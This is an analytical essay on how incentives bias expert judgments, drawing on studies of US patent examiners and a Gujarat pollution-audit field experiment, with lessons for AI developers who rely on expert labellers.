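Differences between companies also suggest that ignorance explains only part of the examiner's share. Alcácer and colleagues found in 2009 that characteristics of the company explained most of the variation in that share. It was highest for foreign applicants, who may know less about US practice, but it was also higher for companies that file many applications and so have plenty of experience. Many companies won patents without listing any references themselves. The 2004 draft found no effect of a company's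 nationality or patenting volume, but the regression compared patents belonging to the same company, so it could reveal little about differences between companies.

Sampat's comparison within companies is better evidence about incentives. The same company contributes more prior art for its more important inventions. Its general knowledge of the field should be similar whether or not an invention is important, so the difference probably reflects how much effort it thinks the patent is worth. Some of the difference could have other causes, such as important inventions going to better lawyers or having more prior art to cite.

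It is also unclear whether an applicant citation came from an inventor, a company lawyer, an outside attorney or a professional searcher. ACC Docket's *Duty of Disclosure for Patent Applicants* describes two approaches for company lawyers. In a targeted review, they check by hand whether each reference matters to the application. In cross-citing, they automatically copy the citations from every related patent, so the copied citations don't reflect anyone's judgment about the invention. Companies typically cross-cite for patents they file in high volume.

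To find a better record of what inventors know, Verluise and colleagues studied the references to earlier patents that applicants sometimes include in the body of a patent, where they describe the invention. These references were about 67 percent closer geographically than examiner citations. From a survey of patent attorneys, they estimate that a reference in the body is 19 to 44 percent more likely to come from the inventor than an applicant citation on the front page is. For a developer who wants inventors' knowledge, the label "applicant" is therefore a poor substitute for a record of who chose the reference.

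### What examiners do with the applicant's references

An examiner may not have relied on every reference cited on a patent's front page. In *Do Applicant Patent Citations Matter?*, Cotropia, Lemley and Sampat (2013) went through the files of more than a thousand patents to see which references examiners had used to reject claims before granting the patent. They concluded that examiners "effectively ignore" almost all the prior art that applicants submit.

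Peter Zura's blog post *Study: Applicant-Submitted Art is Largely Ignored by Examiners* (2010) lists the main figures from a draft of the study. Applicants supplied more than three-quarters of the references but only 12.7 percent of those examiners used in rejections. By these figures, examiners were about twenty times as likely to use a reference they had found themselves. They used 2.9 percent of the foreign patents applicants submitted and 1.1 percent of the other publications, such as scientific articles. The published version reports that 98 percent of the US patents applicants submitted went unused.

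These numbers partly reflect how examiners and applicants choose references. Examiners search for references that will defeat a claim, and they can leave out irrelevant ones. Applicants who leave out a reference risk being accused of hiding it, so they have reason to list weak ones too. Even if examiners read every reference fairly, they would use a larger share of their own references than of the applicants'.

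Cotropia and colleagues tried to rule out some innocent explanations. One is that applicants may write their claims to avoid the prior art they already know, leaving the examiner nothing to object to. But examiners also rarely used references that applicants submitted after writing the original claims. And they appeared less likely to use references that foreign patent offices had found for the same invention, even though those references should be better than average.

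The president of the examiners' union, Robert Budens, called the researchers "biased". In Managing IP's *Examiners' union criticises Lemley study*, he argued that they should have asked whether the examiners' references were at least as good as the applicants'. He said that applicants often submit irrelevant material and that examiners read it anyway. Lemley agreed that comparing relevance would be ideal but said it couldn't be done empirically. Lemley pointed out that US examiners neglected references from European examiners, whose searches US patent lawyers tend to rate highly. Budens replied that foreign offices apply different laws and search for different things.

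Cotropia and colleagues considered two reasons why examiners might neglect good references. One is that searching may be quicker than reading a long list. The other is that examiners may value references they find themselves more than those others give them, which the researchers call a myopia effect. They favoured myopia, but their evidence shows only what examiners did, not why. Budens gave another reason, which is closer to an incentive. He said the office holds examiners responsible for all the prior art, and that he would keep doing his own searches as long as it did.

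According to GAO, the USPTO ran its own test in 2024 with a unit of 36 examiners drawn from all its technology centres. It first surveyed them about how long they took to read applicants' disclosures. The length of a disclosure did not reliably predict the time it took to review. Of the applications with more than 100 references, about 29 percent took less than an hour and about 41 percent took three to four hours.

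In the next phase, which concerned decisions, one group of examiners searched for prior art before reading the disclosure. A second group decided whether the invention was patentable before reading the disclosure. In preliminary results, about 93 percent of the second group kept their first decision after reading it.

This may mean that the disclosures held little that a competent search would miss, in which case examiners could safely spend less time on them. It may also mean that people are reluctant to change a decision they have already made, especially when changing it means more work. GAO's account doesn't separate these explanations. The office could test them by giving the same applications and disclosures to other examiners who have no earlier decision to defend. If they also leave about 93 percent of the decisions unchanged, the disclosures add little. If they change many more,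 the first examiners were probably too attached to their decisions.

Even if disclosures change only 7 percent of first decisions, they could affect many applications. The patent office received about 527,000 new applications in fiscal year 2024. At that rate, examiners would change about 37,000 first decisions after reading the disclosure.

### Do applicants withhold prior art?

When an examiner finds a relevant patent that the applicant left out, the front page of the new patent lists it as an examiner citation. Some of these omissions could be deliberate. In *Strategic Citation*, Lampe (2012) inferred from citation data that applicants withhold between 21 and 33 percent of relevant citations. The rate varied with the size of the company's patent portfolio and with indicators of the patent's value. Companies were significantly less likely to withhold a citation when they applied for chemical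 and drug patents. Lampe checked other explanations and concluded that inventors' and attorneys' familiarity with the references, differences between examiners and the inventor's nationality could not account for the results.

If Lampe was right, this would be an especially troubling form of incentive bias. Applicants would know the correct label and leave it out because they value a patent more than an honest list.

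Kuhn, Younge and Marco (2023) rejected the inference in a reassessment. They argue that Lampe's design is inconsistent with legal standards, including how courts identify strategic withholding, and with standard procedures for handling applications. They then compiled comprehensive data, retested the main claim and found no evidence that applicants withhold citations.

To show that an applicant withheld an earlier patent, a researcher would need evidence that the people responsible for the application knew of the patent, recognised its relevance and did not submit it. Front-page citations are weak evidence on all three points. A company may have known about the patent only through employees who had nothing to do with the application. An examiner who used the patent considered it relevant, but the applicant may honestly have disagreed.

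Verluise and colleagues explain that the patent office may relabel an applicant's reference as an examiner citation once the examiner confirms its relevance. A researcher who relies on the patent's front page could then conclude that the applicant withheld a reference they had actually disclosed, and this error would be most common among the references that mattered most.

For these reasons, Lampe's range is not a reliable estimate of dishonesty, and Kuhn and colleagues have the stronger case. But citation data can't rule out that some applicants hide patents. If an applicant conceals a patent and the examiner misses it, neither cites it, so the front page contains no trace of the omission.

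Some examiners in GAO's focus groups complained of the opposite behaviour. They said that applicants submit large volumes of earlier patents because they know examiners lack the time to read them all. USPTO officials suggested that applicants may instead be afraid of seeming to leave something out. A long list could therefore be meant to bury an awkward reference or to keep the applicant out of trouble, and an examiner can't tell which from its length.

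### US and European examiners of the same invention

Applicants want the patent, so it is hard to compare their judgment with an examiner's. Two examiners in different countries are more alike, and researchers can compare their decisions because many companies apply for a patent on the same invention at both the USPTO and the European Patent Office (EPO).

Lei and Wright (2009), in *Why Weak Patents?*, did this for a sample of US patents whose applications dated from 1990 to 1995. They wanted to know whether US examiners grant weak patents because they fail to recognise them or because the system makes rejection difficult. For each patent, they used a language-processing program to find earlier patents that were similar in wording but that the patent did not cite. If M is the number of these missed patents and C is the number of cited ones, the missed share is

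M / (M + C)

With 15 similar patents missed and 5 patents cited, for example, the missed share is 75 percent.

The two explanations make opposite predictions about how a patent with a high missed share will do in Europe. If examiners cannot tell strong applications from weak ones and spend the same time on each, a high missed share means the search was unlucky. The patent is then more likely to have a flaw that nobody found, so it should do worse. But if examiners can tell the difference, they let strong applications through after a brief search and search harder on weak ones, because they need evidence for a rejection. A high missed share is then a sign of a strong patent, which should do better.

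Lei and Wright found that applicants for patents with a higher missed share were less likely to withdraw the European application, and that the EPO was more likely to grant the applications that remained. This held when they compared patents that the same US examiner handled in the same technology and application year. It also held among patents that the same examiner handled for the same company, so differences in how companies cite are unlikely to explain all of the pattern.

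For almost 35 percent of the US patents, the European application failed. Lei and Wright conclude that US examiners had recognised many of the weak applications and tried to reject them, but gave in when the applicants persisted. They blame examiners' ignorance less than rules and policies that favour applicants, including the examiner's burden of proof.

The European result is an imperfect test of whether the US decision was right, because the two offices apply different laws and a company may abandon a European application for commercial reasons. The missed share is also only a rough measure of the examiner's effort. The patent office did not yet mark examiner citations when it granted most of these patents, so the cited patents may include many that the applicant supplied. Lei and Wright also suggest that weak patents at the margin do not result from a lack of resources. That is hard to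 reconcile with Frakes and Wasserman's finding that examiners grant more patents of below-average quality when they have less time.

Still, the result suggests that experts can have doubts that don't show in their verdicts. A strong patent and a weak one both carry the label "granted", but the examiner may have searched much harder on the weak one. If expert labellers for AI behave the same way, records of how long they searched and what they consulted could help a developer find approvals that the experts doubted.

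### Separating knowledge, incentive and task

Budens and Lemley disagree partly about whether examiners and applicants were doing the same task. Researchers could make the comparison that Lemley thought impossible by mixing the references from both sides, hiding who supplied each one, and asking other examiners which references count against the claims. If the applicants' references counted as often as the examiners', irrelevance could not explain why examiners neglect them. If they counted much less often, most of the neglect would come from applicants listing whatever might be relevant while examiners list what they need.

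A difference in knowledge should shrink when both parties have the same information. The 2024 test gave examiners the missing information only after they had made up their minds. A cleaner test would randomly give some examiners the disclosure at the start and others none, then compare their decisions on the same applications. Any difference would mean the disclosure changed what examiners knew or noticed.

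In 2007, a US court ruling changed little besides applicants' incentive to cite prior art. In McKesson Information Solutions v. Bridge Medical, the court made it easier to prove that an applicant had deceived the patent office. Leaving out a reference became riskier, although inventors knew no more about the prior art than before. According to Managing IP, applicants responded by submitting more references, and Budens said that examiners had been "inundated" ever since. Neither gives a measured increase, but researchers could look for one by comparing submissions from before and after the ruling.

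## Following patent examiners as their time and prospects change

Applicants and examiners differ in their knowledge and duties as well as their incentives. Two examiners in the same office differ less, and comparing one examiner before and after a promotion reduces the differences further. If the examiner's knowledge and the quality of the applications stay the same, the change in approvals measures the incentive's effect, (b₁ − b₀)·z(x).

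This works only if the applications being compared are similar, whether they went to one examiner before and after a change or to two different examiners. The USPTO comes close to meeting this condition. It sorts applications into art units, small teams that specialise in one technology, and a supervisor hands them out within the team. For *Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes*, Lemley and Sampat (2012) interviewed about two dozen current and former examiners and supervisors. Most supervisors assigned applications by the last digit of the serial number, and none seemed to judge an application's merits first.

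### How the patent office allots time

An application is worth two counts in total, and the number of hours an examiner has to earn them depends on the technology and on the examiner's grade in the federal pay scale. Grade 12 is the standard, and for other grades the office divides the standard hours by a grade factor:

hours allowed = hours at grade 12 ÷ grade factor

In GAO's example, a grade 12 examiner gets 16.6 hours to examine an application for a fishing lure. USPTO divides those hours by a factor that depends on the examiner's grade. The factor is 0.55 at grade 5, so a new examiner gets 30.2 hours for the same application. At grade 14 it is 1.35, which leaves 12.3 hours. The table applies these factors to the fishing lure and to satellite communication, a more complex technology.

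| Grade | Factor | Fishing lure | Satellite communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.55 | 30.2 hours | 50.4 hours |
| 7 | 0.70 | 23.7 | 39.6 |
| 9 | 0.80 | 20.8 | 34.6 |
| 11 | 0.90 | 18.4 | 30.8 |
| 12 | 1.00 | 16.6 | 27.7 |
| 13 | 1.15 | 14.4 | 24.1 |
| 13 or 14, partial authority to sign | 1.25 | 13.3 | 22.2 |
| 14, full authority to sign | 1.35 | 12.3 | 20.5 |
| 15, since October 2025 | 1.45 | 11.4 | 19.1 |

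(USPTO puts the lowest allotment at about 19 hours and the highest at about 35, so GAO's fishing lure falls below the official range.)

The hours are an average, so an examiner may spend longer on one application and less on the next. The office divides the hours of credit an examiner has earned by the hours spent examining, which exclude holidays and training. In USPTO's example, an examiner who earns 72.7 hours of credit in 69 hours of work reaches 105 percent of the goal. One examiner told GAO that poor quality brings a mild penalty but that an examiner who misses the output goal loses their job.

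In October 2025, the office raised the output standard from 95 to 100 percent of the goal and tightened several other rules. It raised the factor for grade 15 from 1.35 to 1.45. Production and quality now each make up 40 percent of an examiner's overall rating, up from 30, while meeting deadlines fell from 30 percent to 10. The office also cut some allowances. Examiners used to get an additional hour for reading an applicant's disclosure if it ran to ten pages or more, and now they get it only if the disclosure lists at least 50 references.

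For a grade 15 examiner who only just meets the standard, the two production changes together cut the time for a fishing lure application from 12.9 hours to 11.4, or by 12 percent. At grade 14 the cut is 5 percent. Researchers could compare how the two grades' approvals change after October 2025. Most other reforms of that month apply to both grades, so their effects would largely cancel out. But there may be too few grade 15 decisions for this comparison, because examiners at that grade have historically handled few applications.

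### Experienced examiners and the selection problem

Lemley and Sampat followed nearly 10,000 patent applications from January 2001. They found that examiners with a year or less at the office granted about 66 percent of their applications, while examiners in the same art unit with at least eight years granted 11 percentage points more. On each patent they granted, the experienced examiners also cited an average of 1.7 fewer earlier patents than the new ones, who cited about 6.6.

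A patent from a veteran was also 13 percentage points more likely to have passed without any rejection. Those grants involve little negotiation, which suggests that veterans aren't simply quicker to spot the part of an invention that deserves a patent and negotiate the applicant down to it.

The same pattern would appear if supervisors gave the easy applications to veterans. But Lemley and Sampat found no systematic link between an examiner's experience and the length of the applications or the number of countries in which the applicant had filed. They also checked the EPO's decisions on the same inventions. Experience made no difference to the US decision when the EPO had granted a patent, but veterans were more likely than newcomers to grant applications that the EPO had rejected. The additional approvals were therefore concentrated among doubtful applications, although Lemley and Sampat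 decline to treat the EPO as a gold standard, because it too faces complaints about lax examination.

It is harder to rule out that strict examiners are more likely to leave, which would make veterans more lenient than newcomers even if no individual examiner changed. GAO found that from 2002 through 2006 one examiner left for nearly every two the office hired, and 70 percent of those who left had been there less than five years. Managers said examiners left for personal reasons, but 67 percent of examiners named the production goals as a main reason to leave. Production goals may therefore affect an office's decisions by changing which examiners stay.

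Lemley and Sampat could see which of their examiners had left by the end of 2006. Controlling for experience, those who left and those who stayed did not differ significantly in the number of citations they made. But the study covered applications from a single month, so it could not track how any examiner's decisions changed over time.

### The same examiner before and after a promotion

Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual examiners for up to a decade. They collected the records of 1.4 million applications filed since March 2001 and decided by July 2012, and used freedom-of-information requests to find the grade and experience of about 9,000 examiners. By their account, each promotion cuts the time allotted per application by roughly 10 to 15 percent, except the last two, which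 cut it by 7 or 8 percent. They compared each examiner's decisions at different grades, which removes the effect of lasting differences in strictness between examiners.

Grant rates rose with every promotion. An examiner's grant rate was 2.8 percentage points higher at grade 9 than at grade 7, and 19 points higher at grade 14, where examiners get about half as much time per application. The average grant rate was 68 percent.

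An examiner who reaches grade 14 has also gained years of experience. But promotions don't follow a fixed timetable, especially from grade 12 upwards, so Frakes and Wasserman could estimate the effects of grade and experience separately. With experience accounted for, the rise from grade 7 to grade 14 shrank to 11 points, and it ranged from 9 to 19 across their checks. Estimates for the lower grades depend on the minority of examiners who stayed there unusually long, and may not hold for those promoted quickly.

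The pattern within a grade is the best evidence that promotion matters apart from experience. An examiner's grant rate jumped at each promotion and eventually fell again if the examiner stayed in the grade. After nine years at grade 14, it was about 7 percentage points lower than at the start of the grade. Frakes and Wasserman suggest that examiners gradually learn to build better rejections, but that each promotion leaves them less time to write them. Higher pay probably doesn't explain the jumps, because raises within a grade don't bring more approvals.

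Frakes and Wasserman also reran the analysis without comparing each examiner with their own earlier record, and found the same steady rise in leniency with experience as Lemley and Sampat. When they included that comparison, the effect of experience alone rose by 8 points in the first few years and returned to zero after fourteen. Much of the veterans' apparent leniency therefore came from their higher grades and from which examiners had stayed. A developer who compares senior and junior labellers at a single moment could likewise attribute to experience a difference that comes from rank or turnover.

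### Time or supervision?

The last two promotions also let examiners sign some, and then all, of their decisions without a senior colleague. Less checking might lead them to grant more, but grant rates also rose after the earlier promotions, which don't change the formal rules on supervision.

Supervisors may still relax informally, but the reasons examiners gave for rejecting applications help distinguish the effect of lighter supervision from that of having less time. To reject an invention as not new, an examiner needs one earlier document that covers it. Rejecting it as obvious takes longer, because the examiner usually has to combine several documents and explain why a skilled person would have put them together. Between grades 7 and 14, obviousness fell by 4.4 percentage points as a share of the types of rejection examiners used, from an average of 45 percent. Rejections because the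 law doesn't allow patents on that kind of invention, which need no search, did not fall. Someone who had merely become lazy would have little reason to cut back so selectively. A lack of time fits better, although lighter supervision may have added to the effect at the top two steps.

Examiners also seem to have searched less. Their share of the citations on the patents they granted fell by 4 percentage points, from an average of about 55 percent. This measure is crude because it depends on how many references the applicant listed and leaves out every rejected application.

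Examiners' own accounts are also consistent with this. In a 2010 report for the patent office, which Frakes and Wasserman quote, a junior examiner described "essentially fighting for my life" instead of doing what seemed right.

### Were the additional patents worse?

A higher grant rate is not necessarily a mistake, so Frakes and Wasserman checked whether owners later renewed the patents. Owners have to pay fees to keep a patent in force, and they let worthless ones lapse. Owners were 24 percent less likely to renew a patent after four years if the same examiner had granted it at grade 14 rather than grade 7, and 47 percent less likely after eight years.

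The additional patents alone can't explain drops this large. The estimates imply that an examiner's grant rate rises by roughly 19 points, from 54 to 73 percent, which would make the additional patents about 26 percent of all those granted. Even if owners renewed none of them, the renewal rate would fall by 26 percent, not 47. Hurried examination may also have affected patents that would have been granted anyway, or the estimates may include some trend over time. Renewal also depends on whether an invention makes money, and a valid patent can be commercially worthless.

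A better check is whether other patent offices accepted the same inventions. *Decreasing the Patent Office's Incentives to Grant Invalid Patents* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) describes such a test with the European and Japanese offices, which have similar standards but spend more on each application. After US examiners were promoted, the inventions they approved were less likely to succeed at either office. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that giving every examiner as much time as a grade 7 examiner gets would cut US grants by about 40,000 a year. Their 2014 estimate was 60,000 to 80,000.

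### Drug patents

Examiners' time should matter most where the search is hardest. *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2020) tested this with patents on drugs approved for sale in the United States. Some of these patents cover the active ingredient, while others, called secondary patents, cover features such as the dosage or a slow-release version. Drug companies often file secondary patents years later to delay cheaper generic competitors. Examiners have good tools for searching chemical structures and fairly clear rules for judging them, but they have to search more widely and use more judgment to decide whether a slow-release version of a known drug is obvious.

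Drug companies usually file in Europe as well, so the EPO's decision was available for most of the patents. Frakes and Wasserman compared the year before each promotion with the year after.

| Type of US patent | Change in the share the EPO also granted | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Secondary | −9.7 points | 2.1 |
| Active ingredient | −2.3 points | 1.6 |

The drop for active ingredients could be due to chance, and that sample was small, but the two drops differed significantly from each other. That difference is strong evidence for time pressure, because a promotion brings the same pay, status and independence whichever type of patent the examiner handles. The effect on secondary patents was also larger when the US examiner probably had no access to the EPO's search report.

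In 2010 the USPTO gave every examiner two more hours per application, without changing anyone's grade. Frakes and Wasserman found that the secondary drug patents issued afterwards did better on their measures of validity. The extra time seems to have helped, at least for these patents, but every examiner received it at once, so something else that changed in 2010 could have contributed. The result is hard to reconcile with the position of USPTO officials, who told GAO that more time brings diminishing returns.

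Frakes and Wasserman also estimate that giving examiners 50 percent more time for these reviews would save more in later lawsuits than it would cost the office. Generic drugs would reach the market sooner, but companies might then develop fewer new drugs, and the researchers leave open which effect is larger.

### When the office needs money

The patent office has its own incentive to grant patents, because a rejection costs the office money but costs the examiner nothing. In 2016, examining an application cost the office about $4,200, and a large company paid an examination fee of $1,600. The office made up the difference mainly from fees for issuing and renewing patents, which rejected applicants don't pay.

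Frakes and Wasserman used 4.7 million applications from about 20 years to test whether the patent office grants more patents when it needs the fees. Grant rates change from year to year for many reasons, so they compared groups of applicants within the same period. Large companies pay at least twice as much in fees as small ones, and patent owners in some technologies renew far more often than those in others, which brings in more renewal fees. When fees fell short of the office's needs, its grant rates rose more for the applicants who would bring in the most money.

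Frakes and Wasserman also found that senior examiners responded more strongly than junior ones to the office's financial troubles. Managers could have ordered the response, but this difference suggests that some examiners acted without instructions. An expert's judgments can evidently shift with an employer's finances even when the expert's own pay doesn't depend on the outcome.

### Examiners and their future employers

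Many examiners leave for law firms that write patent applications and argue for inventors before the patent office. An examiner with two years' experience earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a patent attorney can start at up to $160,000. The examiner and the firm also know each other's names, because both appear on the cover sheet of the office's letters.

Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, matched about a million patent applications with lists of the people licensed to represent inventors. Examiners who later joined a law firm had handled 7 percent of the applications. Their grant rate was 8.5 percentage points higher for the firm that eventually hired them than for other firms. This figure accounts for differences in how lenient examiners are overall and how successful firms are overall.

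The extra approvals might have an innocent explanation, which is that a firm sent an examiner good applications and the examiner then wanted to work there. Tabakovic and Wollmann therefore left out the firm that hired the examiner and looked at its neighbours, where an examiner who wanted to live in that area might also have applied for a job. Examiners' grant rates were 5 percentage points higher for firms in the same postal code as their future employer, and 2.3 points higher for firms elsewhere in the same city.

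Examiners also favoured their future employers by 16 points on average in years of strong job growth, compared with 7.4 points in weak years. Personal liking for a firm is unlikely to explain this difference, because it shouldn't depend on the state of the economy.

Another test used where the examiners had gone to college. Like other people, they tended to look for work near where they had studied. Examiners who later left for a law firm had granted more patents to firms near their old college. Those who stayed had not, so loyalty to a home region is an unlikely explanation.

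The favoured patents were also broader and less influential. Examination normally adds about 65 words to a patent's shortest independent claim, and the added words narrow what the patent covers. Examiners added 12 to 14 fewer words to patents from their future employers, although errors in the claims data make this result less certain. Later patents cited the favoured patents 21 to 27 percent less often, though they should have cited them more if the firms had simply sent better applications.

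Together these tests are good evidence that examiners' job prospects influenced their decisions, but they do not show that anyone struck a deal. An examiner may just avoid annoying a possible future employer. These examiners were not bad at their jobs in general, since the other patents they granted received 6 to 9 percent more citations than their colleagues'. Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that banning such moves could discourage talented people from becoming examiners.

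A developer could miss this bias, because an expert can do well on a random sample of items and still favour a few. A reward model would learn the favouritism only if it could distinguish the favoured firms from others, for instance by their drafting style.

### Names and politics

Examiners may also be biased in ways that bring them no benefit. One study found that applications with female-sounding names had an approval rate 3.6 percentage points lower. Another found that examiners' politics were largely unrelated to the outcomes of their cases.

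An examiner gains nothing by rejecting women's applications, so the gap in approvals is not an incentive bias, and changing the production goals might not close it. The gap could still depend on time, if examiners rely more on first impressions when they hurry. Comparing the gap before and after promotions would test that. The finding on politics, by contrast, suggests that discretion alone doesn't bring every personal leaning into an expert's decisions.

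### Which approvals were wrong

If an examiner's grant rate rises from 54 to 73 percent, about 19 of every 100 applications pass that would have failed with more time. The record doesn't show which ones they are. A developer who discarded all 73 approvals to remove those 19 would also lose the 54 that would have passed anyway.

The 19 are not necessarily errors either. Lemley and Sampat point out that their data cannot show whether strict or lenient examiners are right unless we already know whether the office grants too many patents or too few. Frakes and Wasserman assume that examiners with enough time usually decide correctly. The European decisions support that assumption on average but don't settle individual cases. In Lemley and Sampat's sample, the US office had granted 2,180 applications also filed in Europe. By June 2008, the EPO had granted 1,143 of them, rejected 525 and not yet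 decided on 512. It had also granted 128 applications that failed in the United States.

A before-and-after comparison also misses any bias that is present both before and after. Examiners at grade 7 have more time than those at grade 14, but they have a production goal too. If even they have too little time, some bad patents pass at both grades, and subtracting one grant rate from the other cancels these out. Someone who isn't working to the same goal has to judge the applications again to find them.

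## A field experiment that changed how auditors are paid

A pollution reading is easier to check than a patent decision, because an inspector can return to the factory and measure again. This second, independent measurement is called a back-check. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) used back-checks in the Indian state of Gujarat to measure how much auditors misreported and to give them a reason to stop.

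If the back-checker measures the same way as the auditor and has nothing to gain from the result, the auditor's reading minus the back-check equals b·z(x), the whole effect of the auditor's incentive, plus noise.

### Audits that cost less than the measurements

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered highly polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory in the class that Duflo and colleagues studied chose and paid a private audit firm. The auditors were supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in the factory's wastewater and smoke, and report to the factory and the state regulator.

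A factory could shop around for a lenient auditor, even though the rules were strict on paper. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the licence of an auditor who filed false reports.

The price of an audit suggested that many auditors were not taking all the measurements. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480), but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind, cost an estimated 40,000. Auditors and factories said that a factory could get a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them. Factory owners went to court to abolish the audits, complaining that the regulator never followed up on them.

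### What the experiment changed

The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. Within each region, the researchers randomly assigned half of the factories on a provisional list to the new system and then removed ineligible factories from both groups. This left 233 factories under the new system and 240 under the old one.

For the 2009 and 2010 audits, the researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each factory in the first group, and the factory had to accept the assignment. A central fund, not the factory, paid the auditor. In the first year the fee was 45,000 rupees whatever the report showed, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.

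Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20 percent of the readings. Their staff arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same points. The colleges were licensed to audit only a different class of factories, so they did not compete for these clients. Auditors knew the odds of a back-check, but in the first year the scheme set no penalty for a bad result.

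In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. For each pollutant p, the researchers calculated

Δₚ = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) / standard deviation of back-check readings

They averaged these differences for water and for air, then averaged the two results. Because the differences keep their sign, random errors tend to cancel out, and the score mostly reflects consistent under- or over-reporting. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average fee was still 45,000.

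Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of factories under the old system. Nobody told the auditors that this might happen, and the results affected neither their pay nor the regulator's decisions. These visits let the researchers compare auditors' honesty under the two systems, using 1,118 pairs of readings. The shares below follow from their regression estimates.

| System | Back-checks within the legal limit | Auditors' readings within the limit | Gap |
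|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 55.7% | 84.5% | 28.8 points |
| New | 61.5% | 66.9% | 5.4 points |

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as compliant. The new system cut that share by 81 percent. Both figures refer to readings, not factories, because each factory emits several pollutants and may exceed the limit for only some of them.

About 30 percent of factories in each group submitted no audit report in a typical year, which could distort the comparison if the missing factories differed between the groups. When Duflo and colleagues reweighted the data so that the reporting factories resembled the full sample, the estimated reduction in false reports of compliance was 19 percentage points instead of 23, which is still large.

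### Readings just below the legal limit

The false readings clustered just below the legal limit. For suspended particulate matter, the dust and droplets in smoke, the limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, 73 percent of auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 percent of that limit, and 7 percent exceeded it. In the back-checks, 19 percent were in that range and 59 percent exceeded the limit.

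Duflo and colleagues conclude that auditors were making up readings. Readings could also pile up below the limit if factories reduced pollution just enough to comply, or if the government set the limit at a level that most factories could narrowly meet. But then the true readings would pile up there too, and the back-checks were spread much more widely.

An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to choose one just below the limit, because it shows compliance without looking suspiciously good. Invented readings were also unfair to the cleanest factories. Back-checks found very low pollution at some factories, but an auditor who has taken no measurements cannot know which ones they are.

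Announced visits cannot explain most of the false compliance under the old system. Factories knew when the auditor was coming but not when the back-checker was, so they could have run their filters properly only on audit days. But factories under the new system also knew their audit dates, and the gap between their audit and back-check readings was only about a fifth as large.

The new system did not end the pile-up. Auditors still put 39 percent of their particulate readings in the narrow range, compared with 14 percent for the back-checks.

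### The same firms under both systems

The same audit firms reported differently under the old and new systems, so the result cannot be due to more honest firms joining the new one. Nine of 42 firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and 15 of 34 did in the second. When Duflo and colleagues compared reports from the same firm, a reading was 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance if the factory was in the new system. Across all firms, the difference was 15 points.

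The evidence is weaker when the comparison also uses back-checks. Across all firms, the new system raised auditors' readings relative to the back-checks by 0.21 standard deviations, removing nearly 70 percent of the under-reporting. Within the same firms, the estimate was 0.15 and could be due to chance (p = 0.12). A firm may also employ several teams, so different people may have visited the two groups of factories.

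In Gujarat, most of the improvement seems to have come from changing the terms auditors worked under. New auditors on the old terms would have had the same reasons to misreport. Similarly, a developer who finds biased labels may not fix the problem by replacing the labellers.

### What the factories did

More truthful audits also led factories to pollute less. About six months after the last audit, a separate survey found that factories under the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less than those under the old one. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the researchers' own network, reports a 28 percent drop. The size of the drop is uncertain because a few extremely dirty factories under the old system widen the gap. When the researchers capped the top 1 percent of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

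The reductions were mostly in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. When its inspectors found pollution of up to one and a half times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the factory's utilities in less than 10 percent of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70 percent. Accurate reports therefore gave the worst polluters much more reason to cut pollution than factories slightly over the limit.

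### Which part of the reform worked?

Factories under the new system got all parts of the reform at once, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, back-checks and accuracy pay. Duflo and colleagues thought their sample was too small to test each part alone. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor could accept a higher fee and still invent the readings if nobody checked them. With back-checks but no random assignment, factories could continue to hire lenient auditors. And a randomly assigned auditor still couldn't measure pollution if the fee didn't cover the cost.

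The timing gives some evidence that accuracy pay had an effect of its own. Auditors under the new system reported more pollution from the start, before their pay depended on accuracy. Their readings then declined during the first year, probably because factories were cleaning up, and jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began. Readings under the old system did not jump at that point.

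But the researchers also drew the auditors again at the start of the second year, and the number of firms in the new system rose from 18 to 27. They had used the first year's readings to show auditors how the accuracy score worked. The new firms or the feedback could therefore explain part of the jump.

Tentative evidence suggests that back-checks may also have improved accuracy on their own. When the colleges began checking factories under the old system, audit firms that had recently been back-checked at one of these factories became more accurate at others in the group, apparently because they realised that those readings might be checked too.

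The higher fee would probably have done little without the checks. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the measurements properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than skipping them, while the average fee rose by only 21,000. If nobody had checked, the average auditor would still have made more money by inventing the readings.

A reform in Italy gives better evidence on random assignment. Italian mayors used to control which accountants audited their towns' budgets. A 2011 law replaced this with a random draw but left the rules on auditors' pay unchanged. Each town switched when its auditor's term ended, between 2012 and 2015. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, compared towns that switched earlier with those that switched later. Budget surpluses rose by 8 percent and debt repayments by 9 percent, mainly because towns collected more property tax.

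The draw also brought in many new auditors and almost ended reappointment, which 57 percent of auditors had previously received. But the effects were still sizeable in larger towns, where the law allowed only people who had audited a town before. They were also stronger where the last auditor chosen before the draw had been in a first term and could hope for a second, which suggests that the incentive to please the mayor mattered. Vannutelli measured what towns did with their money, not whether the audit reports were accurate.

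Random assignment can give auditors work outside their expertise. Vannutelli also finds larger improvements where the auditor had more expertise, and suggests a possible trade-off between bias and information. An AI developer can limit the loss of expertise by choosing experts at random within a specialty, so that cardiologists still judge the questions about hearts.

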